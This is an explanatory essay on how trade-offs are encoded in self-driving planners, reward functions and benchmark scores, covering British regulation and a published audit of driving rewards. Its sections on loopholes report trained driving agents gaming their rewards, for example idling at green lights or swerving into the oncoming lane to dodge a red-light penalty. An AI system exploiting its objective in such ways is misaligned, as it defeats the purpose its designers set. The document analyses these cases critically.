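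*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes movement as a kind of vocabulary whose elements road users combine to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. Edging forward at a junction is a request to go, and hanging back is an offer to let someone else go. A planner that scores only its own delay, comfort and collision risk has no term for ignoring an offer, so its score leaves out the effect on the driver who waved the car through.

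Close analysis of clips can show that these failures happen and how they unfold, but not how often they happen, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload. The footage is also more than three years old. Driving can also be awkward but safe. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an insurance industry institute's finding that Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and adds that crash statistics miss problems such as blocked bike lanes. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown still maintains that a computer driving a car has to understand social interaction on the road, and that computers still struggle with it.

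People who doubt that anyone could write all this into a planner make at least five separate arguments. It matters whether each one shows that the task is impossible, too expensive, or being done by the wrong people.

### Rules need judgment to apply

Suppose a rule requires drivers to choose a speed that suits the conditions. A second rule could define which speeds suit which conditions, but it would contain terms such as "heavy rain" that also need interpreting, and so would any rule defining those terms. Tennant and colleagues, following Wittgenstein, conclude that rules underdetermine action. They also mention workers who protest by following their contracts to the letter, which soon reveals how much of the job depended on improvisation.

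*Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) applies the point to turning across oncoming traffic. The law typically requires a driver to yield and proceed when it is safe. Engineers know which gaps are unsafe, but not how much extra margin a robot driver should leave.

The choice of margin is a trade-off. Suppose oncoming vehicles arrive at random, one every h seconds on average, and the car waits for a gap of at least T seconds. Its average wait is then

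h·(e^(T/h) − 1) − T

For a vehicle every five seconds, this gives:

| Smallest gap the car accepts (s) | Average wait (s) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 22 |

Under the rule's wording, a driver could use any of these three gaps and claim to be proceeding when safe, although the last makes the traffic behind wait almost four times as long as the first. Nobody can derive the number from the rule, so in that sense the argument does show an impossibility.

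Software may still apply the rule well. Once an engineer has chosen eight seconds, the planner doesn't have to interpret the word "safe". Whether it treats a gap as safe depends on that number and on the system's estimate of how soon the next vehicle will arrive, so both the engineer's choice and the estimate involve judgment. A network trained on enough driving might also learn distinctions that no one can state, much as a learner driver does. That would benefit the car's passengers, but it wouldn't show that the values can be written down, because they would be somewhere in the network and not in a list of weights.

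### Exceptions have no end

The skateboarder missing from California's manual is one of many such cases, along with horses, broken traffic lights and police officers who wave traffic through a red signal. Tennant and colleagues quote the literary and legal theorist Stanley Fish, who concluded that no set of rules could be explicit enough to cover every situation that might arise in a practice.

Commercial fleets run into such situations. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

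Still, a finite program can respond to an endless variety of situations, just as one short procedure can add any two numbers. A cost function will assign a cost to hitting a skateboarder whom no rule mentions, as long as the sensors report the skateboarder's size and speed. But that cost may be wrong if the formula leaves out a feature that matters, such as the meaning of a police officer's raised hand.

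Adding the missing features brings diminishing returns. Suppose the most common kind of exception arises once in 1,000 journeys, the next a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A fleet that had rules for the 100 most common kinds and made a million journeys a week would still meet about ten unlisted exceptions every week. Another 100 rules would halve that to five. Real exceptions needn't follow this pattern, but if they are anything like it, the problem with adding rules is that the work never finishes and each new rule helps less than the last.

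The best reply is that nobody needs a complete specification, since human drivers get their licences without one. In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, Landolfi and Dragan (2018) propose that a car should copy the drivers around it when they all behave in the same way. A car with no rule about ambulances can then pull over for one because everyone else does. In their user study, people were surprisingly tolerant of the mistakes this might cause. But the method needs human drivers nearby who know what to do, so it offers less help on an empty road or in a street full of robotaxis. It also makes the car speed when all the drivers around it are speeding.

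The remaining cases have to be handled some other way, usually by a fallback such as stopping. Streetsblog's contributor wants regulators to test whether a vehicle recognises a situation outside its normal procedures, takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. But Brown complains that stopping already seems to be the default, and that it causes chaos. Stopping protects the car's own passengers quite well but can block an ambulance behind it. So a partial specification is enough only if the fallback is acceptable too, and choosing the fallback means trading one group's interests against another's. California has approached the problem from outside the vehicle. From July 2028, a law signed in September 2026 will require companies to take measures that include providing local incident technicians who can attend on site.

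### Customs are negotiated, and they change

In the "Pittsburgh left", a driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic that has priority. The custom works only if the oncoming driver agrees, and they have about a second to settle it by creeping, hesitating or waving. A rule that fixed which driver goes first would misdescribe the custom.

Negotiation isn't beyond mathematics, however. Researchers often model a driver's willingness to give way with an angle φ, called social value orientation. The driver is assumed to maximise

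cos φ · (own gain) + sin φ · (other person's gain)

An angle φ of 0° describes a purely selfish driver, and 45° describes one who counts both people equally. If letting someone in delays the driver by 2 seconds and saves the other person 10, the driver yields when φ is above about 11° (tan φ > 0.2).

*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimated such angles in lane changes and found that drivers who let the other vehicle in were more prosocial than those who passed first. That link may be partly circular, since the angle and the label "yielding" both describe how the driver behaved in the encounter. A single angle per driver also leaves out the exchange of offers that Brown describes. A more elaborate model, though hard to build, could treat each movement as evidence of what the other driver intends, as the Stanford controller did with pedestrians. Nothing in the argument so far rules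 out such a model.

The harder problem is that automated cars alter the customs they are supposed to fit. Say that a left-turning driver saves 15 seconds if the oncoming car lets her go, and suffers the equivalent of a 60-second loss if it doesn't and she has to brake in the middle of the junction. If the chance that it gives way is q, going first pays when

15q > 60(1 − q)

which means q above 0.8. Among human drivers who give way 70 per cent of the time, she does better to wait for a sign. Faced with a cautious automated car that gives way 95 per cent of the time, she can just go. Engineers who fitted their planner to recordings of the first situation would find that their predictions failed in the second, and that their own car was the reason.

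Drivers can exploit an automated car only if they recognise it, and the US regulator has proposed common standards for optional cyan lamps that would mark vehicles driving themselves. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a member of the public, Maxim Vovenko, who warned that people might cut in front of a marked car or brake-check it, expecting it to compensate. His comment is only a prediction, but the incentive is clear.

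No fixed set of weights can stay right in these conditions, so the developer has to keep measuring and refitting. Refitting also lets the developer influence the custom, since the Pittsburgh left would become a rule if a fleet always gave way and might disappear if it never did.

### Some values share no common unit

A weighted sum puts every value on one scale, and some people deny that this is possible. Philosophers call values incommensurable if no common scale measures them, and a small improvement provides a test. Somebody might think that a minute of delay for thirty bus passengers is neither better nor worse than a bad fright for one elderly pedestrian. If she thought them exactly equal, she would prefer the delay once it was one second shorter. Most people would still be undecided, so they can't have thought the two equal.

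No cost function can represent indecision between two trajectories that persists when one of them improves slightly. If their totals differ, the trajectory with the lower total is better. If the totals are equal, the slightest reduction in either one breaks the tie. A rulebook with unranked rules can at least represent such indecision.

However, even if the designers decline to weigh delaying the bus against frightening the pedestrian, the car will still do one or the other, and which one will depend on whatever values happen to be in the code. Stating the trade-off seems better than leaving it to chance.

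That is right about each decision, but a decision reveals less about values than the reply suggests. In the van example, a car that waits must have a line penalty above 11.25 per second, if the other weights stay as they were. If the same car then passes a second van, where passing saves 30 seconds instead of 55 and everything else is equal, the penalty must be below 5. No single weight fits both choices, yet a human driver might easily make them, perhaps because someone waved her past the second van. The rate at which a driver makes the trade-off can vary from one manoeuvre to the next.

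A person who believes the values are incommensurable can therefore accept that the car must choose, and even build its planner, while denying that the planner's weights measure what a fright is worth.

### Who may fix the terms

Even a flawless formula would not settle who had the right to choose it. The engineer who wanted the law to follow his company's rules thought it was enough that the rules were good. Tennant and colleagues ask whose rules they are, and use the history of the Highway Code to explain why that matters.

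Motoring organisations helped to shape the Code. The first edition carried advertisements for the Royal Automobile Club and the Automobile Association. The Code's architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was the club's vice-chairman, and he urged tolerance for speeding drivers and more control over how pedestrians crossed the road. In the United States, pedestrians gave up the roadway to cars out of necessity, and campaigners then cited this new habit when they argued that pedestrians didn't belong there. Tennant and colleagues see the same process starting again in suggestions that pedestrians should behave more predictably or carry radio tags that cars can detect.

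This is an argument about legitimacy, so better engineering can't answer it. But the history also makes it harder to defend the unwritten rules as a neutral alternative, because they reflect old victories by one group over another. They also include worse habits. Tennant and colleagues cite research in which drivers yielded less often to pedestrians from some racial groups, and research in which drivers of expensive cars were less likely to give way in some places. No highway code contains such rules, but a planner fitted to recorded driving could learn them if its inputs allowed. A written requirement to yield to everyone alike would forbid this and give testers something to check.

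Written weights are also easier to contest than a driver's reflexes, provided that companies publish them. Even then, a resident would have far more to say about how long a car should wait behind a delivery van, or how close it may pass her child's bicycle, than about a jerk weight of 2.2. Public control is probably more realistic over the resulting driving than over the weights themselves, and British law takes roughly this approach.

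### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, after a long review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which reported in January 2022. The Commissions had asked whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. Opinions were divided, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

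Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. When judging whether it is safe, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The government must frame that statement so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make roads safer.

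The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out a draft statement for consultation on 17 June. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The department regards this as higher than the average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It had asked the public what careful and competent driving means, but people gave no clear definition and instead described behaviour such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly.

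#### Judging behaviour instead of numbers

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this for now because Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply the data, safety varies between types of road, and collision figures can be collected only after a vehicle is in use. The lack of data is a severe problem. If, hypothetically, careful drivers had one serious crash in every 10 million miles, a new fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95 per cent confident that it was no worse.

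The draft therefore describes driving in ten principles, covering traffic law, control of the vehicle, hazards, road and weather conditions, predictability, safety for all, vulnerable road users, emergency services, the system's limits and local conditions. Officials have already adapted British driving examiners' assessment framework for use on automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar idea, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

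If no text can settle what "safe" means in every case, it is sensible for a regulator to rely on people who can recognise safe driving, as it does with learner drivers. But an examiner sees only a sample of situations, and a pass doesn't show how the planner will make trade-offs in others. The department also left explainability to other parts of the framework, and none of the ten principles requires a developer to disclose a weight.

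#### What the principles leave open

The wording still includes trade-offs without specifying how much weight each side should get. Under Principle 6, vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and others and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This improves on the Munich planner's equality term in one respect, because it concerns increases in risk rather than gaps between people. Making the safest person less safe would therefore not help a vehicle to comply. The principle leaves others to decide how large an increase is disproportionate.

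Under Principle 1, vehicles should follow both traffic law and the Highway Code, which puts "must" and "should" side by side, much as Tennant and colleagues feared. This is less strict than writing the rules as code, because the minister has to consider the principle but doesn't have to fail a vehicle for each breach.

Under Principle 10, which deals with local conditions, a developer who uses data from human drivers has to use drivers from comparable places who represent unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers. That would screen out some bad habits that a planner can learn from recordings, but it might also screen out useful customs. For example, flashing headlights to let someone through goes against the Code's advice, and the draft doesn't specify whether drivers who do it count as following traffic rules.

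Responses to the consultation, which closed on 9 September 2026, differ on how firm the wording should be. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts argue that "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to express, and that vehicles should actively minimise risk, not merely seek to. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, prefers flexibility. Its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports the choice of behaviours over numerical targets, and asks for further guidance and for assessors to judge behaviour proportionately and in context.

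By mid-October 2026 the department was analysing the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and techUK expects a consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. The government aims to have the whole system working in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis from Uber and the British company Wayve since 3 September 2026. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that each taxi still has a licensed safety driver behind the wheel.

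## An audit of published reward functions for driving

Researchers sometimes publish the weights in their reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) audits how they choose these numbers. The team, from Bosch, Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning, the training method that Li and Okhrin used. They studied 10 of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

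Software trained this way may never calculate the reward on the road. The reward still matters, because it defines good driving during training.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks, which work equally well for cost functions. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Where the audit found it |
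|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | reward for a means of driving well instead of for an outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | a higher total for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Indifference point | more tolerance of crashes than people have | 9 of 9 reward functions |
| Loopholes | trained software earns reward by driving badly | one mild case |
| Missing terms | no term for an outcome that matters | not counted |
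| Redundant terms | two terms for the same outcome | not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | designers adjust the reward until the trained software drives well | all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | the paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 papers |

### Crashing or staying parked

People find it hard to score a drive but often easy to say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car to a certain collision. They could calculate totals for nine of the ten reward functions, because the tenth was for a task in which collisions were impossible. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total than the parked car.

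| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Finished trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Motorway driving with a bonus for overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a bonus for distance from other vehicles | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Only the last two have the right order. (For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and their later results follow from that figure.)

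In the first row, each metre of progress earns 1 point and total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, the amount earned by a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In the third row, the car earns about 225 points for keeping its distance from other vehicles before losing 50 for the crash.

These totals depend on assumptions about speed and route length. One of the seven failures was a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards. They added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers made later rewards count for less. Discounting wouldn't obviously improve the results, because with a typical factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a collision penalty 30 seconds ahead shrinks to about 5 per cent, while the progress rewards before it shrink less.

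All nine reward functions score a finished trip higher than a crash, so software that could always arrive safely would do so, even with one that fails this check. Failing the check matters because no car can be certain of arriving safely, and the reward function then determines how much risk is worth taking.

A single pair of drives is also a very small test. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well the preferences implied by a reward function match a person's. The paper warns that the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

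### Deriving the indifference point

The indifference point is the collision rate at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. Suppose a finished trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0, and a crash halfway is worth 0.5 − C, where 0.5 is the reward for the progress made and C is the collision penalty. If a share p of trips finish and the rest end in a crash, driving and parking are equally good when

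p·1 + (1 − p)·(0.5 − C) = 0

which gives

p / (1 − p) = C − 0.5

The car therefore finishes C − 0.5 trips for every crash. The crashed trip adds another half, so the car covers C trip lengths per collision. For trips of L kilometres,

distance per collision at the indifference point = C·L

The result would be the same if the crash came a quarter or nine-tenths of the way along, because C cancels the reward for C·L kilometres of progress. If C is below 0.5, a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked, so the reward function has already failed the preference-order check.

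For 10 km trips, a collision penalty of C = 10 cancels the reward for ten completed trips, so driving breaks even at one collision every 100 km. Lowering the break-even rate to one collision per million kilometres requires C = 100,000.

Knox and colleagues applied the same method to the two reward functions that had passed the preference-order check. For the junction, the equation is −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is about 0.835, or roughly five safe crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so a collision every 110 metres is acceptable under this reward function. Under the one for crowds, a collision about every kilometre is acceptable.

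For comparison, they estimated a drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the US rate of police-reported crashes for 16- to 17-year-old drivers by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. All nine reward functions accepted more crashes per kilometre than this rough figure, and the strictest, the one for crowds, accepted about 2,000 times as many.

The comparison is loose, because forty metres through a crowd is harder than an average stretch of road and police reports leave out many minor collisions. But correcting for both by a factor of a hundred would still leave a large gap.

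### Small penalties as a training aid

There is a practical argument for small collision penalties. With a penalty of C = 100,000 and 10 km trips, software that crashes more than once per million kilometres scores higher by staying parked. Untrained software crashes often, so it may learn not to move and never get the practice it needs.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give this reason for keeping their own penalty small. Their reward in CARLA gives 100 points for completing a route and subtracts 1 for a collision, which also ends the drive. A car that crashes halfway therefore earns about 49 points, while a parked car earns none, so the design fails the preference-order check. The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) fails a similar comparison. It gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, after which the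 car may keep driving. A car that hits something and still arrives therefore scores 0.25 points more than one that never left.

Knox and colleagues reply that the reward function defines the task, which shouldn't change with the learner's skill. They suggest starting with software that already drives tolerably, or starting with a small crash penalty, C, and raising it to its true value. On 10 km trips, software that crashes every 60 km still gains by driving when C is 5, and the designers can raise C as crashes become rarer.

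The principle seems right, but Knox and colleagues left it to others to show that training works this way. There is also evidence that a lenient reward can produce careful driving, at least in simulation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system that learned by driving among simulated copies of itself. Their reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, with waypoints about five seconds apart, and deducts at most 1 + 0.1v points for hitting a vehicle at v metres per second. At 50 km/h, that maximum penalty cancels the reward for only about 660 metres of progress. Yet Gigaflow's reported average was more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

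If Gigaflow's penalties were of similar size, its cars drove far more safely than its reward required. This is probably because a car can usually avoid a collision without losing much progress, so even a weak penalty is enough to favour avoiding it. The indifference point is therefore a poor predictor of how often the trained car will crash. It matters more where caution means losing a lot of progress, such as when a car might wait a long time for a safe gap in traffic.

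### Rewarding the means

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the true reward to make learning easier. In driving, much of the true reward comes at the end of a trip, and it is hard to work out which of the thousands of earlier actions led to it. Designers therefore also reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving. The audited papers include rewards for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes.

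Such hints fail when good driving requires something else. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The researchers who used the racing game reported that the car didn't take the best line because their reward kept it in the middle of the track. Shaping can also speed up learning while lowering the best performance the software can reach, so a designer may notice only the faster learning.

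Knox and colleagues recommend shaping methods with a proof that the hints can't change which policy is best. The best known, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and pays for changes in it. Without discounting, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole drive, these shaping rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is always zero, every drive from the same starting point receives the same total, so the shaping rewards can't change how those drives rank. For example, if the potential falls by 1 for each metre from the lane centre, a car that moves a metre off centre to pass a cyclist loses a point and regains it on returning. An ordinary lane-centre penalty would subtract points for every moment the car spent off centre.

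Eight of the ten closely studied papers used reward shaping. Only two of the eight acknowledged it, and none separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

Whether a term is a hint or a value can depend on local law. One of the 19 papers rewarded driving in the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this and others don't, so the term measures lawfulness in some states and is only a hint about good driving in the rest. Knox and colleagues count a penalty for entering the opposite lane as shaping, but in the van example the penalty for crossing the solid line represented a legal rule.

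Designers still use these hints. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, penalises distance from the lane centre. Jaeger and colleagues tried to do without them, using a reward that depends mainly on how much of the route the car completes. They compared it with the reward for Roach, an earlier planner rewarded for matching a desired speed, position and heading. The table shows driving scores (higher is better) for two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the experience the software uses for each adjustment.

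| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with hints | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The hints helped at the smaller size, which explains their appeal. At the larger size, the software trained on them got stuck on many routes, where it earned reward for its position and heading without driving. The simpler reward kept improving with scale and reached 64 after 300 million training steps. It therefore does well on the shaping check, although it fails the preference-order check, and its results support the case against hints.

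### Loopholes and missing terms

A loophole lets software earn reward by driving badly. In the classic example, a vehicle drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted the reward. They suggest testing for loopholes by comparing the total reward for an observed drive with that for a nearly identical drive without the bad behaviour.

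In a clearer example from later work, Jaeger and colleagues saw cars trained on the Roach reward waiting at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward there. Red phases in CARLA are long and green ones short, so the car could earn more by waiting for the next red than by driving on. Jaeger and colleagues' own reward removes this incentive because a car can earn at most 100 points per route.

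Sisask and colleagues represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars drove around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected.

None of the ten closely studied reward functions has a term for fuel or wear, and none penalises hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a vehicle. Sisask and colleagues also set no penalty for failing to stop, because their training map of Tartu, Estonia, didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there. In CARLA, their cars often ran stop signs. In 62 per cent of the 117 cases the researchers watched, there was nobody to give way to, but in 14 per cent the car created a dangerous situation.

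Adding terms can also cause problems. If a reward function penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs. They also suggest counting repairs only once.

### Tuning the reward by trial and error

All eight teams that described their process adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with how the trained software drove, much as engineers at Uber and Baidu tuned planners.

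Knox and colleagues object that a reward should define the problem, so nobody should change it to suit one solution. The practical danger is that the final numbers overfit the scenes, learning algorithm and training time that the designers used. Designers probably train the final version for longer than the trial versions, which could bring out behaviour they never saw while tuning. Comparisons between algorithms also favour whichever one the designers used for tuning.

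They allow two exceptions. Designers may tune shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may correct the true reward when watching the car changes their view of good driving. The second exception could cover a lot of ordinary tuning, since people may not know how much room they want a cyclist to have until they see a car leave too little. But an engineer who has just changed a weight may find it hard to tell whether she learned how much room cyclists should have or how her algorithm behaves.

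*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers will think of only some situations. It treats the reward they write as evidence of what they wanted in those situations, and has the software act cautiously in new situations where several aims would fit that evidence.

Language models can now run the tuning loop themselves. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), they write reward functions for driving, and the system judges the results by how often the car completes its task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared such methods on simulated robots instead of cars. It tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. Most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients.

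High scores didn't guarantee good behaviour. Nine of 67 trained policies for walking or crawling earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but the two human raters, both from the research team, found all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm, even though it once pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automating the loop saves engineers' time, but somebody still has to choose the score it optimises.

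### Progress, law and passenger experience

Knox and colleagues also tried to define three terms for a better reward function, and ran into difficulties with each.

Knox and colleagues first measured progress as the share of the route completed. By that measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but they would much rather use the second. The value of being dropped off somewhere depends on what the passenger wants to do there, and a car can't easily tell whether the passenger is going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack. The reward in *CaRL* has the same weakness, because it gives equal credit for each part of the route.

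One option considered was to measure lawfulness by the penalties for breaking the law. These include fines, time in court and imprisonment, which have no common unit. They also leave out harm to other people, and adding it may count some of the harm from collisions twice. Somebody would also have to encode the laws and penalties of every region. The expected fine also depends on enforcement. If the fine for crossing a solid line is $100 but police catch only one crossing in 1,000, the expected fine is 10 cents. A car that used expected fines as weights would obey the law mainly where police were watching.

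Passenger experience includes the fear a passenger feels when the driver brakes late, even if the car stops safely. Surveys could measure it, but people don't always report their feelings accurately, and a questionnaire after every ride would be a nuisance. Repeat use may be better evidence, though people also return because a ride is cheap. Knox and colleagues are confident that passenger experience belongs in the reward but don't know exactly what the term should measure.

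### Pricing everything in money

Even with good definitions, designers would need to weigh the terms against each other. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without separate weights. The total would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the trip affects, with outcomes that have no market price valued by people's willingness to pay.

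For deaths, Knox and colleagues point to the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. They cite the 2020 figure, which was $11.6 million. The value is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and isn't a price for killing a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

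This suits a planner better than people's answers to the Moral Machine do, because it concerns small risks instead of certain deaths. The department also sets an official value of travel time, listed in *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, so delay and death both already have monetary values.

The stopped van example shows the method's main weakness. Passing saves 55 seconds and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. If one collision in 100 is fatal, and we ignore injuries, damage and the law, the risk costs $1.42. For one passenger whose time is worth $20 an hour, the time saved is worth 31 cents, so the car waits. With five such passengers, or one whose time is worth $100 an hour, the time saved is worth $1.53, so the car passes. Passing puts the oncoming driver in the same danger in every case, but the method protects that driver less when the car is full or its passenger is rich.

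Using one value of time for everybody would remove the advantage of wealth, but it would also replace people's actual willingness to pay with a judgment that everyone's time should count equally. The department likewise uses one value for every life, although richer people can generally pay more to reduce their risk. The same method would usually give a lower value of life in a poorer country, so someone would have to decide whether a car should accept more risk to pedestrians after crossing a border.

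Adding up everyone's gains and losses also doesn't make the winners compensate the losers. The passenger would keep the saved minute, while a pedestrian's family would bear most of the loss. Adam Snider of the Governors Highway Safety Association says in Streetsblog USA's *The Financial Costs of the Pedestrian Death Crisis Are Still Stratospheric* (2026) that crash victims and their families rarely receive much financial help.

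Official values for life and health are disputed too, and a planner that used them would inherit the disputes. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, then withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the illness and death that its air-pollution rules prevent. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency thought the figures implied too much certainty.

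Expressing rewards in money also doesn't remove the need for a separate safety standard. Suppose a 10 km trip brings a net benefit of $10 before counting the risk of death. At the official price of $14.2 million per death, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as it kills no more than one person per 14.2 million km. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one per 146 million km. The reward function could therefore still favour driving that is about ten times as deadly as the US average. Staying parked is too weak a comparison, because most passengers could travel with a human driver instead.

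## nuPlan and NAVSIM: the weights inside the benchmarks

Researchers usually test a new planner on a public benchmark, which scores simulated driving with a formula. That formula has weights too, and a team that wants a high score has to build a planner that drives according to them. The weights are public for two widely used benchmarks, nuPlan and its offshoot NAVSIM.

### How nuPlan grades a drive

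*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which is built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car in a recorded scene for 15 seconds. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements ("non-reactive" traffic) or respond to the car using a simple car-following rule ("reactive" traffic). Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, because the designers found their behaviour hard to model.

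The score for a scene is

score = multipliers × (5·time to collision + 5·progress + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort) / 16

Each mark runs from 0 to 1. Time to collision is how soon the car would hit something if it kept its present speed and direction. The mark for it depends on keeping that time above a minimum. Progress is measured by comparing the car's advance along the route with the human driver's. The four multipliers cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but collisions and driving direction can also receive 0.5. If any multiplier is 0, the score for the scene is 0. The benchmark averages the scene scores and usually reports the result out of 100.

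The speed limit is in the weighted part, so a planner can raise its score by speeding if it makes enough extra progress. Suppose one plan keeps to the limit and scores 0.85 for progress, while another loses 0.1 on the speed-limit metric but scores full progress. Before the division by 16, the second plan gains 0.75 points for progress and loses 0.4 for speeding, so it gets the higher nuPlan score.

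Crossing into the oncoming lane is scored differently, through a multiplier. A car that goes round the stopped van may lose half or all of its score for the scene. But a car that waits behind the van for the whole 15 seconds, in a scene where the human driver went round, fails the progress multiplier and scores zero, as it would for hitting a pedestrian.

### NAVSIM's 5:5:2

NAVSIM uses a 120-hour selection of the same recordings and gives the planner camera and lidar data. The planner commits to one four-second trajectory, and the simulator checks it against the recorded movements of everyone else, who never react. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the score as

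score = no collision × drivable area × (5·time to collision + 5·progress + 2·comfort) / 12

Hitting a road user or leaving the drivable area makes the score zero, and hitting a static object halves it. The first version has no term for the speed limit, traffic lights or stop signs. If a plan passes both multipliers, the rest of the formula rates these pairs of plans as equals:

| Plan | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score |
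|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 10/12 |
| Fast and rough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10/12 |
| Standing still | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 |
| Full progress with a near miss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 |

The first pair of weights makes full marks for comfort worth 40 per cent of the possible progress. On a stretch where the car could safely cover 40 metres, a planner loses no points by driving roughly if that gets it 16 metres further. Under the second pair, a near miss lowers the score no more than staying put does. Since a collision scores zero, driving scores higher on average than standing still until about 42 per cent of scenes end in a crash, by the same reasoning as the indifference points in the reward audit.

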